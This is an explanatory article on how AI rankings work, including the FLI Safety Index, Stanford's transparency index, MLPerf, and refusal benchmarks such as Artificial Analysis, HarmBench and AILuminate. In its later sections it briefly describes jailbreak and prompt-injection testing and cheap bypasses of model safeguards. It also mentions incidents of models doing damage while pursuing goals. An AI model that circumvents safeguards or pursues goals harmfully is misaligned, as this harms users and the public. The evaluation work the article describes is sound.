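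FrontierMath has since gone from almost impossible to nearly solved. OpenAI gives Astra 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part, and calls it saturated. Two of Anthropic's models score 87.8% in the same table, although Anthropic didn't commission the problems, so a high score doesn't require privileged access. The gap between the companies amounts to about four problems, because Epoch AI's corrected version of June 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has only 43. OpenAI revised some of the figures after the launch, including Claude Fable 5.1's score, which fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%, according to TNW.

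### MLPerf and the choice to stay away

Unlike these benchmarks, MLPerf includes a company in its official results only if the company enters. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf to measure how fast computer systems train AI models or produce answers with them. In the closed division, entrants must use an equivalent model and method, so that differences in speed come mainly from the hardware and its software. The open division allows more freedom.

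Entrants inspect one another's submissions before MLCommons publishes the results. During this review, a company can withdraw an entry or move it from the closed division to the open one. The published results are therefore well checked, but they leave out withdrawn entries and systems that companies tested privately and never submitted. MLCommons also requires anyone who compares results in public to state differences between them, such as the division. Under a similar rule for ARC-AGI-3, anyone comparing Astra's 99.9% with other scores would have had to name the harness.

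Nvidia is the most consistent entrant. AMD and server makers such as Dell also take part, and Google has entered its own chips in some rounds and skipped others. Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, has long stayed away. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, has said that the company would rather spend its engineers' time on customers. This is believable, because tuning a system for the benchmark takes skilled work that Nvidia can staff more easily than a small competitor can. But a company that expected to lose could conveniently give the same reason, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies.

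Staying away doesn't seem to have ruined Cerebras' business. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy computing capacity from it in a deal reportedly worth more than $10 billion. A customer of that size can run its own tests before it signs, but a smaller buyer depends more on published results and may never consider a chip that doesn't appear in them.

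## The AI Safety Index: companies that answer the survey and companies that do not

The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index whether or not they cooperate, whereas MLPerf results include only companies that enter. The institute also sends the companies a survey and reports who answered. Some companies have started or stopped answering, so readers can compare their grades before and after the change.

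### How reviewers reach a grade

The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, partly from Arena's ranking of the most capable models, and collected evidence on them until 3 June. The index sorts this evidence into 37 indicators in six domains: information sharing (ten indicators), current harms (nine), risk assessment (six), safety frameworks (four), governance (four) and existential safety (four). Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

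Seven outside reviewers graded the domains closest to their expertise. Each reviewer read the evidence for a domain, weighted the indicators at their own discretion and gave every company one letter grade, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), rather than scoring each indicator separately. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much any one indicator affected a company's score.

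The domains count equally even though some have more indicators than others. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would count two and a half times as much as each of the ten information-sharing indicators.

The Institute emailed the survey on 20 April to fill gaps in the public evidence. The Institute says the survey has 35 questions, though its sections add up to 34. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, nine about safety practices and teams, six about outside testing before release, and three about how the company uses its models internally. A company can skip any question, but the Institute publishes the responses in full after grading, so competitors and regulators can read them.

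### Who has answered

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its AI Safety Index in November 2024 and graded six companies. The next edition, in July 2025, graded seven, according to *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) answered the survey, and the other four companies left it blank.

Five of the eight companies answered the survey in December 2025. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* reported that Meta was the only American company that hadn't, so four of the respondents were American. The fifth was almost certainly Z.ai, because in 2026 it skipped the whistleblowing questions by choosing "No changes since last year".

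| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No answer | Answered, C+ | Answered, C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Answered | Answered, C+ | Answered, C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | Answered, C | Answered, C | 2.01 |
| Meta | No answer | No answer, D | Answered, D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Answered | Answered, D | Answered, D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | No answer, D- | No answer, D- | 0.87 |
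| xAI | Answered | Answered, D | No answer, F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No answer | No answer, D | No answer, F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | No answer, F | 0.33 |

The Institute has described this record confusingly. In the December 2025 press release, Cumming wrote that five companies had participated in the survey "for the first time", but OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had already answered in July. The statement makes sense only if Cumming meant that this was the first time as many as five companies had answered. The release also lists all eight graded companies as "participating", including the three that left the survey blank.

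In its 2026 report, the Institute says that xAI failed to submit a response "for the first time since the first edition". This means that xAI answered both surveys in 2025, but the wording leaves unclear whether it answered the first one, in 2024. The report doesn't list the respondents for that year.

Participation in the survey rose during 2025 but has since stalled at five companies, because xAI dropped out when Meta joined. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Axios that more than half the companies had taken part, compared with little or no interest at first (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

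### A clean split between the two groups

In 2026 the five companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83 points, and the four that didn't averaged 0.58. Every respondent ranked above every non-respondent, which would happen by chance only once in 126 times if answering were unrelated to scores. The December ranking, as Tech Brew reported it, split the same way, with the five respondents above Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

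The two companies that changed whether they answered the survey also moved in the ranking as we would expect if refusal were penalised. Meta began answering and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

Much of the gap between respondents and non-respondents is probably a selection effect, so it is weaker evidence of a penalty for not responding than it appears. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish long safety frameworks and test results that reviewers can read without any survey. Excluding those three companies shrinks the gap from 1.25 points to 0.52.

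Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are a closer match, since both are Chinese companies that release model weights and haven't published a safety framework. Z.ai answered part of the survey and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud didn't answer and scored 0.87. Both got a D for information sharing, the domain that gives credit for answering. Z.ai's partial response brought no obvious advantage, though it might have gained more if it had answered the whistleblowing questions.

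xAI's fall has other plausible causes. Reviewers failed it on current harms, citing reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual abuse material involving children and that people had used it to create fake nude images. They also found "gaping holes" in its risk assessments. The 2026 edition had a new indicator for serious safety incidents, which probably made the Grok reports count for more.

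DeepSeek's results also suggest that something other than the survey affected the grades. DeepSeek didn't answer the survey either time, but it too fell from a D to an F. The 2026 scores are consistent with a rule that a D requires at least 1.0 points. If the same rule applied in December, DeepSeek lost at least 0.53 points and xAI at least 0.35, so xAI may have lost no more than DeepSeek.

Besides answering the survey, Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, which now covered the risk of losing control of an AI system, and had done more internal and external testing. Reviewers also noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. That change could explain both the better grade and the decision to answer.

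### The points for answering

Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If those indicators counted equally, answering could directly add at most 4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07 points, to a company's overall score. That is far too little to explain the gap between the two groups.

A difference of 0.07 points could still change a letter grade. Meta's 1.32 is just above the 1.3 needed for a D+, so with 0.07 fewer points it would have received a D. xAI's 0.65 is just below the 0.7 needed for a D-, so 0.07 more points would have raised it from an F to a D-. Neither company's rank would have changed. The real effect could be smaller or larger, because reviewers grade a whole domain at once and may have ignored the survey indicator or given it extra weight.

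Letter grades and ranks matter because they are what most readers see, and news reports don't always get them right. The Agence France-Presse (AFP) story that NDTV published swapped two Chinese companies, putting DeepSeek, which hadn't answered the survey, in fifth place and Z.ai, which had, in eighth.

Giving companies points for answering the survey encourages them to disclose more. But reviewers can already reward a useful answer under the indicator it concerns, so the extra points also reward uninformative answers. They also mix cooperation with the Institute into a measure of safety. The Institute could publish a second score without this indicator so readers could see whether it had changed any company's grade.

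### Answers that reviewers never see

A company that doesn't answer the survey may lose more because reviewers don't learn about its unpublished good practices. The clearest example is the indicator for the quality of whistleblowing policies, where the Institute marked each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether the policy protects contractors. It gave 0 wherever it had no information.

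| Company | Average mark | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 4.7 | Survey answers and a published harassment policy |
| xAI | 1.0 | Survey answers from December 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | Published code of ethics |
| Mistral | 0.5 | A short public statement |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | None |
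| Z.ai | 0.0 | None |

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, yet it did slightly better than OpenAI, which has one. The difference came from what Google had told the Institute. For example, Google got full marks for protecting employees who go to the press after other channels fail, while OpenAI got 5 and Anthropic 0.

If reviewers had converted these marks directly into grades and weighted the four governance indicators equally, Google DeepMind's overall score could have dropped by up to 0.10 points on this indicator without its survey answers. That is more than the direct credit for answering. The full drop would have lowered its overall score from 2.01 to 1.91 and its grade from C to C-.

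Mistral says publicly that it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it hasn't published the policy. If the policy is as good as Google's, Mistral could have gained about 0.09 points by describing it in the survey, on the same assumptions. Together with the credit for answering, that would have brought its score to about 0.49, which is still a failing grade but would have put it above DeepSeek and out of last place.

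xAI's mark suggests that stopping may cost less at first than never having answered. The Institute reused xAI's answers from the previous edition, so reviewers could still see them. They described a fairly weak policy, however, and they will become less useful as they age.

Answering the survey can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its own use of new models, and it admitted that testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Institute criticised this delay and advised OpenAI to assess the risks before such use. OpenAI also said that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body about serious incidents. For xAI and Mistral, the Institute could write only "No information found".

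Companies' incentive to be candid therefore depends on how reviewers treat unanswered questions. On governance, some reviewers found too little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported whistleblower or retaliation cases there. All three still received an F in that domain, so silence didn't protect them. But a company can skip a question whose answer would embarrass it, answer the rest, and still get credit for responding.

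Reviewers can't check every favourable answer either. Anthropic and Meta both said they had largely put their safety frameworks into practice. The Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official statements are true, which favours exaggerated answers over modest ones.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral gave its reasons only after the grades came out. It told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, and argued to Axios that the Index penalises open models. It said companies that use its models can decide how to adapt them and add whatever safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

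Tegmark replied that the Institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response to the survey. His reply addresses any complaint that Mistral had no chance to contribute, but not the objection to the framework.

That objection is partly reasonable. One indicator assesses whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. Tests of the original model also don't cover controls that a business adds later. But some users will add no controls, and people who want to misuse the model may remove those it already has.

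The framework also gives some credit for openness. In the indicator on support for outside safety research, the Institute counts Mistral's published weights as deep access for researchers. Many of Mistral's low marks are unrelated to its weights. For example, it signed the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which include publishing a safety framework, but it hasn't published one. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and they scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Openness may have lowered Mistral's score somewhat, but it doesn't explain why Mistral came last.

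### Rules written for other countries

Chinese companies could make a different complaint about fairness. Several indicators depend on voluntary pledges and published policies, which are common among American companies. China relies more on binding rules, which require companies to register algorithms, assess security before launch and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines and suspension of the service. A Chinese company could therefore take precautions required by law and earn little credit for them on indicators of voluntary commitment.

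The Institute tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain. The panel also includes Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University of China and the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

The summaries seem to have helped, because the Institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their country's regulations. But it criticises the companies for relying on government guidance instead of developing their own plans for extreme risks.

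Other differences are harder to correct. One indicator asks whether a company has reported to the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers. The three Chinese companies have not. The Institute notes that they aren't based in a G7 country, but leaves reviewers to decide whether to excuse them. Almost half the survey is about whistleblower protection, for which China has no legal framework. A Chinese company may have less to report there, which would make answering less attractive.

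### The Institute as a campaigner

According to its website, the Institute also began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Axios pointed out that several reviewers share the Institute's concerns about advanced AI.

In October 2025 the Institute gathered signatures for a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Index now counts a company's endorsement of the statement as an indicator for information sharing. Z.ai's chief executive was the only leader of a graded company to sign. The survey is also an indicator in this domain, so companies can get credit on two of the domain's ten indicators for supporting the Institute's own projects. With equal weights, the two could be worth about 0.14 points.

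This gives a company a reason to distrust the Index, but there is little sign that it has stopped companies from answering the survey. Google and Meta, which have both opposed AI safety laws, answered it in 2026. The Institute also publishes its indicators and evidence, so a company that suspects bias can point to the entry it disputes.

### Has the Index changed what companies do?

The Future of Life Institute says the Index is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, but he gave no example of a decision it had changed.

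He was more specific with Tech Brew, citing Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy. The Index probably caused some of that openness, since Google disclosed details in response to the survey. But describing a policy doesn't improve it, and Google still hadn't published the policy itself by 2026.

Meta told the Institute that it was developing new procedures for employees to report AI risks. The procedures would cover any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, uses almost the same wording and requires developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The law is therefore more likely than the Index to have prompted Meta's new procedures.

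Companies have moved the other way on more demanding commitments. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. These four companies ranked highest, and all answered the survey. Z.ai and DeepSeek have appeared in at least three editions without publishing a safety framework.

So far, there is better evidence that the Index has changed what companies disclose than that it has changed how they develop AI. Mistral, which entered the Index in 2026 without a published framework, may offer a further test. If it publishes one before the next edition, its bad grade could be a reason, but so could regulation, since Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models.

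## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: who files a report and what it changes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only what companies disclose, so it shows more clearly than the AI Safety Index how a ranking affects disclosure. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that developers can adapt to many uses. A company earns one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies by publishing the required information about its main model. The indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data and electricity; the model itself, including its risks; and what happens after release, such as who uses it.

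### Three editions

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) says the project aims to encourage developers to share more. For that first edition, a Stanford-led team searched the internet for information on ten companies and let each company dispute its score. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to file reports, and scored only those that did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote most of the indicators. The researchers again asked for reports, but wrote six themselves for important companies that hadn't filed.

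| Edition | Companies asked for a report | Reports filed | Companies scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | None | None | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 23 | 7 | 13 | 41 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, reports that 30% of companies agreed to file in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. All seven that filed in 2025 had also filed the year before.

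The 2023 and 2024 averages are not fully comparable. In 2023 the researchers could miss information that a company had published somewhere obscure. In 2024 the company could point them to it or publish new information. Every company scored in 2024 had also volunteered to take part.

The researchers then changed the indicators in 2025, keeping only nine as they were, adapting 36 and adding 55. Many indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A few became easier, since a company can now earn some points by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

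The list of companies changed too, which explains much of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41. Five companies that had averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped off the list, and four newcomers averaging less than 22 joined it. Nine companies have scores for both years. Seven of them scored lower, and the average for the nine fell from about 55 to 49, so there was probably some real decline, but it was much smaller than the overall drop of 17 points.

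### What companies disclosed in 2024

The 2024 edition provides the best evidence that taking part changes what AI companies do. The 14 companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without these disclosures, the average score would have been about 44.

Some of this information was specific and hard to find elsewhere. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, emitting the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs published its first model card, a summary of a model's properties, for its Jurassic-2 model.

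Other disclosures took less effort. Companies disclosed the most new information about labour practices, largely because several clarified that they had not used data workers to build their models. OpenAI's only change was a clarification about detecting AI-generated content, and its score rose by one point.

The companies released the information in their reports or updated their documents because of the Index, which is stronger evidence of its effect than a higher score alone. Some might have published the information later anyway. Several told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about transparency, so the Index may have worked partly by giving companies a way to respond to existing pressure.

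The effect didn't always last. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the computing power, energy and emissions involved in training, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these for its newer model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. Companies seem to have decided what to reveal separately for each model.

### Filers and non-filers in 2025

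| Company | Filed a report in 2025? | Score, 2024 | Score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Yes | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | No | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Yes | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Yes | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | No | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | Yes | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | No | Not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | No | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | No | Not scored | 14 |
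| xAI | No | Not scored | 14 |

One passage in the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the published average works only with the scores in the table.

The seven companies that filed a report averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. The groups overlap, though, with filers scoring from 31 to 95 and non-filers from 14 to 46. Anthropic scored higher than four of the filers without filing a report, and DeepSeek, which also didn't file, narrowly beat Meta, which did.

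Wan and colleagues think the gap exists mainly because a company can report facts that outsiders would struggle to find, such as how it organises its staff. But companies that file may also be more open in general. To check this, the researchers compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a model's weights or terms of use. Filers averaged 4.6 out of six and non-filers 3.5. Writing a report can't explain that difference, so at least part of the overall gap is probably a selection effect.

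Six indicators are too few to settle how large that part is. On those six, the filers' lead was equivalent to about 18 points out of 100, compared with 29 on the whole Index. But all 13 companies earned the points for the same two of the six indicators. Without those two, the lead rises to about 28 points out of 100, nearly the same as on the whole Index.

Anthropic and Mistral had filed in 2024, so their scores show what happened when a company stopped filing. Anthropic lost five points, and four of the companies that filed both times lost more. Mistral lost 37, but it had also switched from a main model with public weights to one with private weights. It lost all 15 of its points for information on how it had built the model.

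Anthropic refused to write the original report, but it responded extensively when the researchers sent every company its draft score. This stage raised scores by almost ten points on average across all 13 companies. A company can therefore leave most of the work to the researchers and still correct their mistakes.

### Leaving without a score

A company that doesn't file a report may receive no score, or the researchers may write a report for it and score that. xAI didn't file in 2024 and received no score. It didn't file in 2025 either, but the researchers wrote a report for it, and it tied for last place with 14 points. They chose xAI and Anthropic as companies at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models, and Mistral to represent Europe.

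Ten other companies that the researchers contacted in 2025 received no score, though the paper names only nine. Z.ai and Stability AI didn't reply, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. Microsoft and Stability AI had both filed reports in 2024 and scored close to the average. The 2025 chart doesn't show whether either company has become more secretive, and readers would have to go to the paper to learn that both were contacted and didn't file a report.

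This kind of exit protects a company much better than leaving the AI Safety Index survey blank, which still results in a grade. It also makes the average less reliable. If the companies that left disclose less than those that stayed, the industry is less transparent than the Index suggests. The problem was worse in 2024, when no company received a score without filing. Cohere and Inflection had scores in 2023 but declined to take part then, so they disappeared from the list.

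One company that declined in 2025 said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell mainly to businesses. The paper doesn't identify these companies. The third company's reason is not very convincing, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. However, such a company may already give its customers the information privately and see little benefit in publishing it.

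Some companies take part in one ranking but not another. Z.ai ignored the Stanford request but answered the AI Safety Index survey in July 2025, while Meta filed a report for Stanford and left both of that year's surveys blank. A general dislike of outside scrutiny therefore can't fully explain either company's refusal.

### Why the largest developers finish in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46 and finished between fourth and ninth, a range that included only one other company, DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues suggest that the five companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

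The companies' earlier scores fit this explanation. In 2023 the five ranged from Amazon's 12 to Meta's 54. By 2025 Amazon had risen to 39 and Meta had fallen to 31. But extreme scores often move towards the average anyway, and Amazon's first score may have been low partly because the researchers had to find all the information themselves.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can disclose almost everything the Index covers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes from the wide range of scores that companies' own priorities matter more than industry-wide incentives. The two explanations can both hold if incentives differ between companies. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know where the training data came from before they build a product on the model, and it advertises its models as trustworthy. But Amazon, which the researchers also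 class as selling mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

IBM may also have less to lose from disclosure. It said its model cost $10 million in total, and Writer said its own cost $7–8 million. A company that has spent far more on a leading model has more valuable secrets to protect. Google, for example, told the researchers that its computing figures could help competitors work out its methods. IBM's score is therefore a poor guide to how much the same openness would harm Google.

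Meta's 29-point fall is harder to reconcile with the idea that large companies avoid low rankings. Meta filed a report and still finished behind DeepSeek, which hadn't filed one, and only five points ahead of Alibaba. It lost points in all three parts of the Index and released no technical report for Llama 4. Meta stayed out of the bottom four, but a company worried about its rank would probably have tried harder to stop the fall.

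If the researchers are right, Meta should now have a reason to improve, while Anthropic should have little reason to. The next edition could test this, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The paper by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is the journal version of the 2025 edition.

### Points for paperwork

One objection to the Index is that it rewards companies for filling in forms. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples the researchers supplied. Two companies with the same practices could score differently because only one assigned staff to write them up. A company earns no point for a fact it doesn't state, even one it considers obvious, such as who owns the computers it used for training. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's effort considerably affects its score.

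Bommasani and colleagues defend requiring explicit statements because this lets anyone check the scores without guessing what a company meant. Such checks matter particularly for IBM's result because the Stanford centres behind the Index have partnerships with IBM and Google. The 2025 paper states that these ties did not affect the results, and outsiders can compare the published reports with the scores.

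The researchers also tried to make the 2025 edition fairer to companies that didn't file. They searched for information themselves and also used an AI agent, a program that can search on its own. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information the researchers had found on eight. The researchers checked its findings and combined them with their own. This reduces the disadvantage of not filing, but it can't uncover information that a company has never published.

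Filing a report doesn't guarantee a high score either. In their reports, Amazon acknowledged that it didn't publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Both companies scored lower than Anthropic.

A more serious limitation is that the Index gives points for disclosing a practice, good or bad. A developer that reveals it pays its data workers badly can earn the same point as one that reveals it pays them well. IBM's score of 95 therefore shows that the company is unusually open, not that its models are safer than Anthropic's or Google's.

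## Safety tests run on the models themselves, with and without the developer's consent

A ranker has to test a company's model to learn how it responds when somebody asks for help with a crime, because the company's disclosures can't show this. The ranker needs the developer's consent mainly when the public can't use the model.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis added a safety ranking, the Safety Index, to its Intelligence Index. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the ranking as a measure of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The Safety Index covered 56 models at launch.

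Four of its five evaluations adapt public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. CyberSecEval, which Meta developed, includes requests for help with cyberattacks. OR-Bench consists mainly of harmless requests that sound harmful, to test whether models refuse too much. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth evaluation, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model still refuses when the user tries common tricks to get around its safeguards.

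*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) presents 500 expert-written prompts about threats to national security and public safety, each with its own checklist of four to seven points for judging the reply. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart, and a model gets one score for giving dangerous help and another for refusing needlessly (Scale Labs, *Fortress*).

If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis therefore averages how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it helps with harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. The choice of weights can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 80% and answers 98%. In an arithmetic average with two thirds of the weight on refusals, A leads by 86.7 to 86. With equal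 weights, B leads by 89 to 82.5. Buyers should therefore look at the two rates separately, since a hospital and a software company may care about different mistakes.

The first version of the Artificial Analysis index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and chemical or biological weapons. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is often a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. A low score is therefore hard to dispute, since no developer can plausibly claim that it wants its model to help with these harms. In the launch article, Artificial Analysis says it created the index partly because of recent incidents in which models did damage while persistently pursuing a goal, but a test of whether a model refuses a request won't detect that behaviour.

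### Why open models are tested without filters

Artificial Analysis aims to copy what a determined attacker could do. It tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, where users can't turn off any safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests or replies. It runs open models itself without classifiers, because anyone who downloads a model can leave them out.

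This is a sensible way to measure the risk of misuse, but it lets the developer of a closed model raise the model's score by adding a filter to its service, without changing the model, while the developer of an open model gets no credit for publishing a filter alongside it. Mistral's complaint about the AI Safety Index, that businesses can add their own controls, is therefore more relevant here. A bank that plans to run an open model behind a good filter may be safer than the model's score suggests.

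In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, says that a company hosting an open model needs to know that the model has reasonable alignment by default. The unfiltered result is therefore relevant to businesses too, and can help them work out which filters they need.

### Partners and absentees

Artificial Analysis launched the index alongside a list of risks to businesses, which it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. It names 24 other supporters, including AI21 Labs, Scale, Hugging Face and Gray Swan. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are not among them. They may have declined, or Artificial Analysis may not have asked them.

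Artificial Analysis can still rank the models of a company that stays off the partner list, but the company gives up some influence over the method, since the partners helped identify the harms that the index covers first. That influence could matter more when Artificial Analysis expands into bias and privacy, where developers disagree more about the right answer.

A developer can help build a ranking and still score badly on it. Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it had developed with Nvidia. One of the tracker's tests covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on this test, with attacks succeeding 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, but says it pays for the public ones itself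 and keeps control of the findings.

### HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's dashboard

Stanford's HELM Safety, which began in 2024, includes a simple refusal test that quickly became too easy. The test uses 400 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. The original HarmBench disguises its requests with 16 methods of attack, whereas HELM asks for each harmful thing directly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated. A high score shows that a model refuses obvious requests, but is weak evidence of whether it would resist a determined attacker.

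Two other parts of HELM Safety are saturated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* has 450 prompts, some dangerous and others that only sound dangerous, and the lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* has 100 blunt requests about severe harms. Artificial Analysis may delay saturation by including adversarial tricks, but developers can train against those too once they are well known.

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard tests for a wider range of faults, including deception and overconfidence. It shows safety results beside capability results, so readers can see whether the same models lead on both.

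### AILuminate and its hidden prompts

MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf speed tests, involved developers more closely in its safety benchmark, AILuminate. University researchers worked on it with technical staff from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and MLCommons published the first grades in December 2024. The benchmark has about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and hate. Developers can use half of the prompts to check their progress in private. MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official test, so developers can't award themselves an official grade.

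Except for the highest grade, the grades compare a model's unsafe replies with those of a reference system based on small open models.

| Grade | Number of unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all replies |
| Very good | Less than half as many as the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

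If the reference system gives 200 unsafe replies to 12,000 prompts, a model with 99 would be rated "very good" and one with 601 would be rated "poor". A model would need fewer than 12 to be rated "excellent".

None of the first models reached the top grade. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE were rated "very good", while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model were rated "good". The list also included a "poor" grade for OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI.

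Broad grades also weaken the race to overtake that Chen and colleagues describe, because a developer gains nothing by removing a few more unsafe replies unless this moves its model into a higher grade. But models with the same grade can differ a lot. In the example above, one "good" model could give almost three times as many unsafe replies as another.

Testing a model already on sale with the hidden prompts requires no more help from its developer than Artificial Analysis' tests do. MLCommons needs a developer's cooperation mainly when the developer wants a grade before launch.

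### Do more capable models get better safety scores?

If safety scores rose with capability, a safety ranking would add little to a capability ranking, and the leading developers would have no reason to avoid it. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on standard capability tests into one capability score, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score.

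Scores on some safety tests closely followed models' general capability. One such test was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A model that knows more facts is less likely to repeat them, so a developer could build a more capable model and present its higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Scores for bias and resistance to changing attacks were much less closely related to capability. More capable models looked more dangerous on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons.

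A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores are closely linked to capability, because a model that understands requests better may also be better at spotting harmful ones. But readers shouldn't credit the developer's safety work for an improvement that would have come from a larger model anyway.

The models in that study are now old, and later results suggest that the developer matters a great deal. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Four models are too few to measure a correlation, but the result shows that leading models don't always have strong safeguards.

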